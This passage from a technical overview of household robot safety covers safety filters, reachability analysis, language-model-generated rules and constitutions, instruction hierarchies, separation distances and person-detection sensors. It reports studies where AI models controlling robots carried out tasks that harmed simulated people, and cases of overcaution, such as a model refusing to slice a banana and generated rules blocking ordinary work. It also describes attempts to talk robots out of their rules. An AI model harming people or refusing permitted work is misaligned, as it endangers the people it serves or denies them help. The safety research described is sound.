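where the engineer chooses the constant a. Suppose a is 1 per second and d₀ is half a metre, and the model asks for 0.5 metres per second throughout. At a gap of 2 metres the limit is 1.5, so the filter does nothing. At 0.8 metres it cuts the speed to 0.3, and at half a metre it stops the robot. In theory, a robot that keeps to this rule approaches the half-metre line ever more slowly and never crosses it.

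If the person walks toward the robot at speed w, the gap shrinks at v + w, and the limit becomes v ≤ a (d − d₀) − w. The table shows the effect of a slow walk of one metre per second.

| Gap | Highest speed, person standing | Highest speed, person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Back away at 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Back away at 0.9 m/s |

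Once the gap is less than 1.5 metres, the robot violates the limit if it moves forward or stands still. If it can reverse at only 0.5 metres per second, then below one metre it has no permitted movement left and needs a separate plan for stopping safely. Even if it keeps reversing at full speed from a gap of one metre, the person comes within half a metre after one second and reaches the robot a second later. Their relative speed at contact is 0.5 metres per second, which is above the 0.43 metres per second calculated for a humanoid's impact with the chest.

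The constant a also affects how far the tea tilts. With a at 1, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second starts to slow half a metre before the line and brakes at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, which tilts the surface of the tea by about 3 degrees. With a at 5, the robot keeps its full speed until 10 centimetres before the line, then brakes up to five times as hard, which tilts the tea by about 14 degrees even without sloshing. A filter based only on the gap can therefore keep the robot's arm from hitting someone but still let the tea spill on them.

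### Reachability and backup controllers

The simple rule above assumes that the robot can change its speed at once. Real robots need time to brake, so in some situations failure is unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second that can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared without spilling its load needs 25 centimetres to stop. If someone steps out 20 centimetres ahead, the robot will either hit them or have to brake harder and risk a spill.

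Reachability analysis finds all such situations in advance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the basic equation:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

In this equation, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and ℓ(s) is the safety margin in that state, which is negative if a failure has already happened. The predicted next state after action a is f(s, a). V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from s, if it always takes the best available action. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The same calculation also gives the best evasive action in each state.

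Exact solutions are practical only for simple systems. If a computer divides each variable into 100 steps, a vehicle described by two coordinates and a heading has a million states. An arm with seven joints, each with a position and a speed, has 10²⁸ states, and including variables for an object such as a mug adds more.

Runtime assurance uses the same idea with less calculation. The robot has a backup controller simple enough to verify, such as one that slows down over a second and holds the mug level. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep everyone safe after the model's next proposed movement. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The maker then has to verify only the monitor and the backup, even if the VLA is opaque. For a generalist robot, though, it is hard to find a backup that suits every task, since slowing down and holding still is wrong for a hand wiping a hot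 burner.

### A safety layer for robot foundation models

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues added a safety layer to existing robot models without retraining them for safety. Their method is called ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". For example, if the robot's hand must stay above a table, ATACOM removes the downward part of each proposed movement near the surface and keeps the sideways part, so the hand moves along above the table without hitting it.

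Engineers first write every limit as a formula, g(x) ≤ 0. ATACOM turns the formulas into a geometric surface, the constraint manifold, and works out which directions run along it from the robot's present position. The movement it carries out is

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B a_model

The matrix B converts the model's output into permitted directions. The drift term compensates for changes in the constraints that would happen even if the robot did nothing, and the error term brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over a limit. In the tests on a real arm, the model produced 15 movements a second and the layer updated its corrections 60 times a second.

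For those tests, the researchers trained π0, a VLA, on about 300 demonstrations of putting fruit and balls into a box. They covered the arm with imaginary spheres, drew boxes around the obstacles in the camera images, and required the spheres to stay out of the boxes. Every run with the layer was safe, but without it the arm often hit the table when picking up fruit. In the more cluttered tasks, the arm without the layer also often knocked over obstacles, even when it completed the task.

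With the layer, average success stayed about the same, though it was somewhat lower in the hardest task, and the average time rose from 23 to 25 seconds. In the easiest task, the robot became faster and more successful because it no longer spoiled its grip by hitting the table.

The team also fine-tuned another model, OCTO, to play air hockey in simulation, and tested each stage of its training over 500 episodes. OCTO kept to the limits with the layer but violated them heavily without it, even though all its demonstrations had been safe. This is good evidence that training a robot only on safe examples does not ensure that it will be safe.

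In a home, the boxes would be the weak point. The researchers drew them by hand to make them reliable, and the set-up needed several depth cameras. A cat that jumped onto the table would have no box until the software detected it. A box around an open cupboard would keep the robot away from the shelves, so putting away cups would need a more detailed shape. A push or other disturbance can also take the robot over a limit, but only by a bounded amount, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), which sets out the theory.

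### Learning to predict toppling and spills

There is no convenient formula for when a vase is about to fall over, so Nakamura and colleagues have the robot learn one. Their latent safety filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change them. People label images that show failures, and a classifier learns to recognise those failures in the latent state. The filter then runs an approximate reachability analysis on the world model's predictions, which lets it learn which actions lead to a spill without causing more real spills. If the robot's next action would bring it too close to a state from which it can't avoid failure, a learned safety policy takes over.

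In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against contact would not have worked. Over 50 starting positions, the robot toppled a block in 36 percent of runs without the filter and in 20 percent with it. It lifted the green block safely in all the other runs. In one sequence of 28 steps, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks were going to fall, while the classifier detected a failure only at the end.

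A robot using a competing method, which estimates the risk of each action, toppled blocks in 28 percent of runs. With a stricter threshold, it still toppled them in 22 percent and left the task unfinished in 70 percent.

The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. To make the robot prone to spills, they trained it to lift the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained robot, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

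This is an impressive result for a hazard so hard to specify, but the filter is far too unreliable for hot tea. With only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be between about 8 and 55 percent. The filter also worked with new colours of Skittles bag and a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Kitchens contain many more kinds of container than were tested.

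Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the safety policy can all be wrong. The filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include some accidents. A maker could record spills using cold water, but it would be harder to stage a toddler pulling the mug off the table.

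### What the guarantees depend on

Even a mathematically proven limit depends on a correct model of the robot. The contact formula uses the arm's effective mass, which changes with its posture and load. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO's estimate of this mass is usually too high, which only makes the robot slower than necessary, but that in some postures it is too low, so the permitted speed is too high.

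The filter also depends on accurate measurements. In the barrier function example, if the person is 60 centimetres away but the camera measures 90, the filter allows 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.1, even though it calculates correctly. Detecting a person reliably is difficult in itself, and no filter can correct for someone the robot has not detected.

Finally, someone must encode a hazard before a filter can guard against it, which Tölle and colleagues call the key limitation of their method. For example, a filter that checks only the distance between arm and pitcher would not prevent the accident with the lamp cord. Constraints based on the meaning of objects may fill some of these gaps. The latent filter reduces the work because people label failures instead of writing formulas, but they still have to think of the failures.

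Tsai and colleagues add that a limit can become wrong during a task. They ask whether the active constraints are still the ones safety requires, and whether the robot can still satisfy them. For example, a speed limit set for a mug with a lid is wrong once someone takes the lid off to add milk, but the filter will keep enforcing it.

### What the limits cost

Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot could trivially satisfy the standards by staying switched off. They calculated how much caution slows a common research arm, an unloaded Franka Panda. The arm may move at about 1.5 metres per second near a person's chest if it knows which body part it might touch and that the person can move away, but at only 0.10 metres per second if it must always assume that it could hit a face that cannot move back.

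That difference could decide whether a robot is worth buying for a factory, but it matters less in a home. If a robot empties a dishwasher of 30 items and moves its arm 60 centimetres each way for each item, the arm travels 36 metres. This takes six minutes at 0.10 metres per second and 24 seconds at the higher speed, but few people will wait beside the robot while it works. A household robot can therefore often use the cautious limit, and the maker then does not have to prove that the robot can tell a face from a shoulder. Slowness is a more serious drawback when the robot needs to act quickly, for example when a pan is smoking on the hob.

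Distance limits will probably hinder a household robot more than speed limits. In a narrow kitchen with two people cooking, a robot that has to keep half a metre from everyone may spend most of its time backing away. It also cannot hand anyone a mug or help them out of a chair. If the maker relaxes the minimum gap for such tasks, the robot has to rely on contact limits, which deal with single bumps. For contact that lasts, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, argue that an assessor would also have to consider how long the robot presses, how much power it transfers and whether the tissue has time to recover. Current limits do not adequately cover this, so a maker whose robot helps people stand up has to work out its own.

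## Rules about objects, people and meaning

Limits on speed, force and distance would not stop a robot from putting a fork in a microwave, because it can do so slowly, gently and without touching anyone. The danger comes from what a microwave does to metal. To avoid semantic hazards like this one, the robot needs rules about what things are, such as "no metal in the microwave".

A written rule can stop a robot's arm only if the robot recognises the objects, infers which rule applies to them, turns that rule into a constraint on its movements, and enforces the constraint. An error at any step is enough to make the rule fail, as the steel cup example shows.

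| Step | What should happen | An error that defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Software identifies the microwave and the steel cup | It labels the cup "cup" and loses the fact that it is steel |
| Infer | A language model concludes that the cup must stay out | It assumes that all cups are suitable for microwaves |
| Constrain | Software marks the inside of the microwave as off limits to the cup | It puts the marked region ten centimetres too far to the left |
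| Enforce | The safety filter blocks any movement into the region | It checks the position of the hand, but the cup sticks out in front |

### A cup of water and a dry sponge

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built all four steps into a system for a robot arm. Software first combined 50 to 200 images of a scene into a 3D map and gave each object the closest label from a fixed list of categories. The system then queried GPT-4o, a language model, about each object. When the arm held a cup of water near a laptop, for instance, the right answers were that the cup must not pass above the laptop, the arm should be cautious near it, and the cup should stay upright.

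The answers became three kinds of constraint. For "above the laptop", the software extended the laptop's shape upward beyond the arm's reach, and the safety filter kept the hand out of the resulting column. For caution, the filter lowered the hand's speed limit for approaching the column, to a quarter of its usual value in one demonstration. For staying upright, the filter only discouraged rotation, because a strict limit could have left the arm with no permitted movement. The hand's median rotation speed was 75 percent lower with the cup than with a dry sponge, which may be enough to prevent spills from a half-full cup of water but probably not from a mug of tea filled to the brim.

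In the main experiment, people steered the arm by remote control in eight combinations of scene and load, with five runs of each. When the arm held a cup of water near some books, it was breaking at least one constraint 70 percent of the time without a filter and 65 percent of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, it never broke one. With a dry sponge in the same scene, the collision filter alone was enough.

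These zeros show that the enforcement worked, but not that the rules were right, because the researchers counted violations of the rules GPT-4o had produced. They checked the rules separately against more than 50 correct ones. When the system asked about one object and relationship at a time, GPT-4o found 99 percent of the correct rules, but only 60 percent of the rules it produced were correct. At those rates, in a kitchen that needed 100 rules, it would find 99 and add 66 unnecessary ones. Results in new homes may be worse, since the researchers adjusted the wording of their questions until the accuracy was good enough.

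An unnecessary rule is usually better than a missing one, but a robot that isn't allowed to hold a hot pan over the sink can't drain pasta. In a user study, the filter did not slow people down: they moved 132 bottles an hour with it and 120 without it. But the study tested only one simple task, and a robot with 66 unnecessary rules may often be blocked by one of them.

The filter also stopped a learned control program from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. Only the arm moved objects in the mapped scenes, so the experiments do not cover cases such as somebody sliding a laptop under the cup.

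### Inferring rules on the move

A household robot cannot photograph every room 50 times before each errand. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) presents CORE, a system that infers rules while the robot moves through an unfamiliar place. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, generates short expressions from the camera image, such as ON(floor) for a safe area or AROUND(wet floor sign) for a dangerous one. It can use BETWEEN to mark the gaps in a row of traffic cones as off limits.

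Other software finds the named things in the image and uses depth measurements to place them on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. For each square, CORE counts how many measurements belonged to safe and unsafe areas:

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

The robot may enter squares where this value is at least 0.5, so a square with six safe and four unsafe measurements counts as safe. A maker could choose a stricter threshold, but that would close more routes that are harmless. The distance to the nearest unsafe square then serves as the barrier function for a safety filter of the kind described earlier.

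The researchers ran 30 trials, five for each of six tasks, on the four-legged robot Spot in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In three of the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller steered it somewhere it should not go, and in the other three its route was safe. CORE acted correctly in 26 of the 30 trials. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all the safe routes but prevented none of the unsafe ones.

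One of CORE's four failures came from an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other three came from misidentifying something or putting a constraint in the wrong place. Enforcement caused no failures in these trials or in 60 simulated ones. This suggests that a maker with a limited budget should work on recognition and rule inference before refining the filter. With so few trials, though, the true success rate on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere between about 69 and 96 percent.

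In the simulated trials, the robot also did much better when it saw its surroundings before writing its rules. CORE succeeded in 95 percent of the trials. A version that had to write its rules before seeing the place succeeded in 55 percent and prevented only about one unsafe action in six. Its rules were too generic and worked mainly where there was an obvious warning sign. Homes have few wet floor signs, so rules a manufacturer writes at the factory may do even worse there.

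However, the vision-language model took about four seconds per answer on a powerful graphics card, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels two metres in that time. In two simulated trials, the model identified the danger too late. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that at least 90 percent of journeys will be safe if their estimate of how often the system detects hazards is right. A robot that carries four drinks a day could meet that guarantee and still enter an unsafe area every two or three days.

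### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what has already happened, as in the earlier example of the dirty cloth, and a map of safe and unsafe squares cannot express them. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can:

G ¬(microwave on ∧ metal inside)

¬(wipe table) W (cloth clean)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The first rule forbids running the microwave with metal inside, whether the metal went in before or after the microwave started. W means "until, if ever", so the second rule forbids wiping until the cloth is clean.

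A program can check each planned step against such rules. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) does this for robots that plan with a language model. According to Tsai and colleagues, it tracks the rules during a task and rejects high-level actions that would break them. If the plan is to switch on the microwave while a fork is inside, the checker rejects that step every time, whereas a language model might reject it once and allow it another time.

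The checker depends on accurate information, which Safety Chip assumes it has. If the camera software reports that the cloth is clean, the formula allows the robot to wipe the table with it, even if it is dirty. SafeManip, another project that Tsai and colleagues describe, has a similar rule about contaminated tools but gets the facts from a simulator. Safety Chip's checker also works on whole actions, so it could approve "carry the mug to the sofa" but have no influence on whether the tea spills on the way.

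### Written constitutions

Sinha and colleagues are right that nobody can list all the rules by hand. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had language models write them. The result is a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that the maker puts at the start of the model's prompt.

The Google DeepMind researchers started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. They used a model to suggest a dangerous change to each one, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to make the change. The model then wrote instructions for the new scene, some good and some bad, and a rule to prevent the bad ones. Another program merged thousands of these rules and left out any that repeated or contradicted earlier ones.

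Another step was to find cases where a rule gave the wrong answer. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the model amended the law to allow for minimising harm. It could repeat this process many times, but the rules became longer and more general.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether an instruction was unacceptable in a given situation and checking its answers against human judgements. They report that the best constitution scored an average of 84.3 percent across two conditions, where guessing would give 50. In the normal condition, it scored 87.7 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for the model without any constitution. In the other, they prompted the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad, so that correct answers had to come from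 the written rules. The model then scored 80.9 percent with the constitution and 33.6 percent without one.

For an ordinary model, then, the best constitution added about four percentage points. This comparison slightly favours the constitution, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The best constitution was about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel, and would slow down every decision. On questions based on hospital injury reports, only six generated rules raised the score from 89.7 to 94.7 percent, while Asimov's three laws lowered it to 87.6 percent.

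The ASIMOV benchmark has had two successors. One, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), gave models a rule about the robot's own body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to suitable objects in an image. Depending on the model, 38.6 to 75 percent of the answers broke the rule. The leading models of September 2025 correctly named the likely injury in over 90 percent of written scenarios, so they were much better at recognising danger in text than at applying a physical limit to an image. Letting them reason for longer helped.

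The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests what a model does when it is in charge of a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model should refuse tasks that violate the robot's operating limits, trigger a stop in an emergency, keep the VLA from attempting tasks it is unlikely to complete, and ask a person when an instruction is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's new reasoning model its safest yet at following safety constraints but gives no scores.

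### Permitted tasks or forbidden ones

Instead of the menu of permitted tasks described earlier, a robot could have a list of forbidden actions and accept everything else. Each kind of list works badly for some requests.

| Request | List of permitted tasks | List of forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass me that odd-looking thing" (a harmless toy) | Refuses, because nobody listed it | Accepts |
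| "Close the microwave" (a cat is in the way of the door) | Accepts and may hit the cat | Accepts, unless a rule covers animals near doors |
| "Slice the banana" | Accepts, if the list includes preparing food | May refuse, if a rule protects fragile things |
| "Put the drain cleaner next to the juice" | Refuses, unless the list has a broad entry such as "tidy up" | Accepts, unless a rule covers storing chemicals |

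In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues regard cutting the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. That disagreement is a reason to let households amend some rules.

The cat example comes from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In 34 of them, the instruction sounded harmless and only the image showed the danger. The model GPT-6 Astra correctly identified closing the microwave door as risky when asked about the cat. When it controlled the robot, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but the robot hit the cat anyway. A list of permitted tasks would not have helped,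 because closing a microwave is a reasonable task for a robot.

For safety assurance, a permitted list is a better starting point than a forbidden list. Omitting a task from a permitted list makes the robot less convenient, while omitting a hazard from a forbidden list may lead to someone getting hurt. An assessor can also test every entry on a permitted list. Each entry still needs conditions that rule out unsafe situations, such as "close the microwave only when nothing is in the path of the door".

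### Where the rules should live

Developers disagree about whether to train a robot's main model to follow safety rules or to put the rules in a separate part that checks the model. SafeVLA (2025) takes the first approach and uses constrained learning, which in its general form is

maximise J_task(π) subject to J_harm(π) ≤ d

Here π is the robot's policy, J_task is how well it does its tasks on average, J_harm is the average harm it causes in training, and d is the most harm the developer will accept. The robot learns to work around hazards, so nothing has to interrupt it at the last moment. It may also learn skills that are hard to express as rules, such as how to hold a wet glass.

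However, the limit applies to an average. Suppose the developer accepts one serious mistake per 1,000 tasks, and a toddler appears in one training task out of 1,000. A robot that makes a serious mistake every time it encounters a toddler, and at no other time, is within the limit. Tsai and colleagues add that the evidence for such methods still depends on the training objective and the situations the developers tested. An assessor also can't find the rule about toddlers by inspecting the network.

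Among the models Chang and colleagues tested was a VLA with safety training. It caused harm in 20.9 percent of the dangerous episodes, compared with 19.0 percent for the standard version, and neither ever refused by staying still. This is only weak evidence against safety training, since both models usually failed at the tasks and the training may have been designed for other hazards.

Kim and colleagues (2026) and Robey and colleagues (2026) are among the researchers who favour separate modules. A maker can inspect and test a module by itself, and retraining the main model leaves the module unchanged. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a "safety brain", an independent system that would check every command to the robot's body against its own constitution, but they did not build it. Tsai and colleagues point out that the proposals for layered safeguards offer research agendas and architectures,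 and that none is yet an established method of end-to-end assurance.

A separate module has drawbacks too, because it adds delay and may have to be a "safety generalist" of the kind mentioned earlier. Sinha and colleagues want safety to influence every stage of development, from the choice of training data to the hardware. They reject the idea that developers can build a capable robot first and add safety afterwards.

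Large developers combine the two. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts and can trigger separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If the main model and the checker each miss one steel cup in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss one in 100. If they use the same camera and similar vision models, they may miss the same cups, in which case the second layer adds very little.

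A maker should therefore use both safety training and a separate module with readable rules and its own sensors. Safety training can make dangerous commands rarer, which is valuable even if nobody can say exactly how rare. A safety claim that others have to check should rest, as far as possible, on the separate module.

### Will capable models need separate rules?

If caution improves along with skill, a sufficiently capable model might not need a list of 300 rules. Today's best models have learned most of what such a list would contain. Chang and colleagues tested 12 models on their set of dangerous scenes, with three wordings of each instruction. When asked whether carrying out an instruction would be risky, ten of the models answered yes for more than 87 percent of the instructions.

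The same models often went ahead with dangerous tasks when they controlled the robot. Only two of the 12, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, refused because of the danger in more than 70 percent of episodes. Across all 12, the robot caused harm in 37 percent of episodes. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's working notes never mentioned the hazard or the victim. The worst category was poisoning, which included placing medicine within a baby's reach. The models caused harm in 61 percent of poisoning episodes, probably because moving a closed bottle looks harmless.

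Supporters of the objection can point out that the two safest models caused harm in about a quarter of episodes, while the worst did so in 70 percent. The researchers also gave the models no safety instructions and limited them to brief reasoning. The tests were simulated, and harm meant reaching a dangerous arrangement. A careful maker could surely get better results from the same models.

But a quarter is still a lot, and better models may fail in ways that are harder to correct. In two-thirds of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful episodes, it identified a danger and tried to work around it. For example, it put medicine beside a baby while taking care not to touch the baby, when the real hazard was the medicine. A separate rule that medicine must stay out of children's reach would have covered this case, however confident the model was in its plan.

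Chang and colleagues also found that reminding the models in the prompt that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37 to 30 percent. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before they acted made almost no difference. Since the models answered direct questions well, a simple safeguard might be to ask a second copy of the model whether each task is risky before the arm moves. But the researchers asked that question only about dangerous instructions, so it is unclear how many harmless tasks this check would block.

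Even a model with flawless judgement would need some rules from outside, because it cannot see that a guest is allergic to peanuts or that this family keeps its cleaning products in old juice bottles. Sermanet and colleagues give three more reasons for external rules. A shared constitution holds models that have learned different things to one standard. The small, fast models that suit robots may lack safety knowledge that larger ones have. People can also read a constitution, argue about it and change it.

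### Who may change a rule

Sermanet and colleagues intend users to add and remove rules to suit their homes, and write that "Humans have the final say". But people in the same home may want different things. For example, the owner may have banned hot drinks upstairs, but a guest may ask for tea in the bedroom and a five-year-old may tell the robot that Mum said it was allowed. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, notes that a test like ASIMOV-Agentic does not settle what a given robot is authorised to do at a given site.

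Developers of language models deal with a similar problem by means of an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the developer's system prompt takes precedence over the user's prompt when they conflict. Asimov's laws also form a hierarchy, since his robots must obey people except where obedience would injure someone. A version for a household robot might have four levels:

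1. The maker's fixed limits, which nobody in the home can change.
2. The owner's settings, such as the ban on hot drinks upstairs.
3. Requests from anyone else in the home.
4. Writing on objects and voices from a television, which the robot uses as information and never obeys as commands.

Under this order, the guest gets tea in the living room and the child's message changes nothing. But a strict ranking would also let the robot ignore a child who shouts "stop", or a guest who says that peanuts could kill them. It would be better to let almost anyone make the robot more cautious, but let only the owner relax a rule, and only within the maker's limits. Similarly, a bottle's label should be able to add a restriction, such as "keep out of reach of children", but not remove one by saying "safe on all surfaces".

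This principle has exceptions, because more caution is not always safer. If a child forbids the robot to touch a pan of smoking oil, obeying could let a fire start. If someone says "stop" while the robot is helping a frail person out of a chair, the robot should finish lowering or supporting that person before it stops. The maker has to decide such cases in advance and put them in the top level.

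The owner's authority has limits too. Tsai and colleagues point out that an authorised command is not necessarily physically safe. An owner may mistakenly believe that the mug is cool or that the baby is asleep in another room, so the robot should check what it can. Some people will also try to talk a robot out of its rules, which is a good reason to keep the maker's limits where no instruction can change them.

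These rules assume that the robot knows who is speaking. A teenager may sound like a parent, and a guest's voice is new to the robot. If the robot cannot identify the speaker, it can treat them as a guest, which may slightly inconvenience the owner but does not relax any rule. A label is harder to check, because it may be legible but no longer describe what is in the bottle.

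## Detecting that a person is present

A rule against carrying hot tea past a toddler works only if the robot detects the toddler. "Person detection" combines four abilities, though engineers often treat it as one. Detection in the narrow sense establishes that a body is there. Classification distinguishes an adult from a child or a dog. Localisation measures where the body is, sometimes separately for the head and each hand, and prediction estimates where it will be a second later. For example, a pressure mat at the kitchen door detects people very reliably, but it cannot distinguish a ten-year-old from a large dog or predict where either will go next.

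Safeguards differ in which of these they need.

| Safeguard | Classify? | Locate? | Predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when anything enters a zone | No | Only whether it is inside | No |
| Slow down as someone gets closer | No | Distance | No, if the rule assumes the worst |
| Move faster near a chest than near a face | Body part | Each body part | No |
| Keep hot drinks away from children | Adult or child | Roughly | Helpful |
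| Walk around someone in a hallway | No | Position | Yes |
| Hand over a cup | Adult or child | The hand | Yes |

Misclassification can also switch off a safeguard. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview with the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, describes a robot that must first recognise that it is approaching "a human, not a stone pillar". A factory scanner can skip that step and stop the robot for anything that enters its field. In a living room, where people keep moving chairs and dropping bags, a robot that stopped for every unexpected object would get little done. Software that distinguishes people from furniture can avoid these stops, but it may classify someone asleep under a blanket as part of the sofa.

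### How much distance a robot needs

Industrial robots that share a space with people can use a method called speed and separation monitoring. It sets a protective separation distance, the shortest distance the standards allow between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of the 2025 industrial robot standard, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. It adds six distances:

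S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance.
- C allows for reach, meaning how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
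- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a household robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.80 metres in that half second. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and, if it brakes evenly, another 0.075 metres while stopping. Together they cover 0.975 metres, before any allowances.

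*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives measured values for the allowances. The best methods in the paper located body parts to within about 15 centimetres in depth when the person was less than four metres from the camera, and the robot's own position was off by about one centimetre. Bricher and Müller set C to zero because the depth error already covers it. With these figures, the separation distance is 1.14 metres.

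A small kitchen might have counters along both sides and three metres of floor between the end walls. A robot 50 centimetres wide standing in the middle would have 1.25 metres of floor between it and each end wall. A person takes up about 30 centimetres of that, so the gap between the person and the robot would be at most about 95 centimetres. The robot would have to stop whenever anyone was in the kitchen.

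Three published examples give very different distances, although all assume the standard walking speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres, before allowances for reach and for error in the person's position, for an arm that reacts in 0.004 seconds and stops in 0.1 seconds. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for an arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the person's travel alone comes to 0.85 metres.

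*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move at only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. That would reduce the distance in the kitchen example to 0.74 metres. But running children are more common in homes than in workshops, and a child running at three metres per second would increase the distance to 1.84 metres.

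These arms can also brake hard, but a robot carrying a full mug of tea would spill it. If the robot brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it takes one second to stop. In that case the person covers 1.92 metres and the robot 0.35, and with the same allowances the separation distance grows to 2.43 metres, more than twice what the robot needs without the tea.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid robot's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only measure the worst case and use that. The humanoid may also be walking toward the person.

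Detection also takes time. With the neural networks Bricher and Müller tested, a person could travel up to about 1.4 metres in view of the camera before the robot reached a safe speed. They used an older graphics card, so a current system should react faster. Because the person's travel is the largest term in the formula, every tenth of a second saved in reacting or braking shortens the distance by at least 16 centimetres.

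### What each kind of sensor misses

| Sensor | Crawling child | Someone lying on the floor | Person behind a door | Darkness | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | May be hidden by furniture or by the robot's own arms | Unusual pose, perhaps under a blanket | Misses | Misses, unless it has infrared light | May report a reflection as a second person |
| Laser scanner at ankle height | Detects, but as an unidentified object | Detects most adults, may pass over a baby | Misses | No effect | Beam bounces, so positions are wrong |
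| Radar | Detects movement well | Weak signal if the person is still | Sometimes detects through a thin door | No effect | False echoes |
| Touch-sensitive skin | Only on contact | Only on contact | Misses | No effect | No effect |
| Worn tag | Misses a child without one | Detects, if worn | Detects | No effect | Little effect |

Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Tech Briefs that one NIST installation used laser scanners at workers' ankle height. This works well for standing adults, but in a home, a beam 20 centimetres above the floor would miss a baby lying on its back below it and a hand reaching across the counter above it.

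Radar works in the dark and raises fewer privacy concerns than a camera, but it finds people mainly by their movement, so it can miss someone who is still. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (Trinh, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a furnished room of a care home. Seven volunteers lay on the floor in five places, as if they had fallen, while a radar sensor on the wall recorded ten frames a second. The manufacturer's software found the person in 82.3 percent of frames on average, and an improved method in 91.6 percent. In the worst case, the figures were 27 and 40 percent.

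That may be good enough for a care home, where the system can wait 20 seconds before it alerts a nurse, but a robot moving at half a metre per second travels ten metres in that time. If the robot acted on half a second of radar, it would have only five frames, and where detection is worst it could easily miss the person in all five.

Trinh and colleagues also list the weaknesses of worn devices, which people forget, take off or break when they fall. The toddler and the visiting plumber will probably not have one. A tag is therefore a useful extra for one frail resident but a poor basis for deciding that nobody is there.

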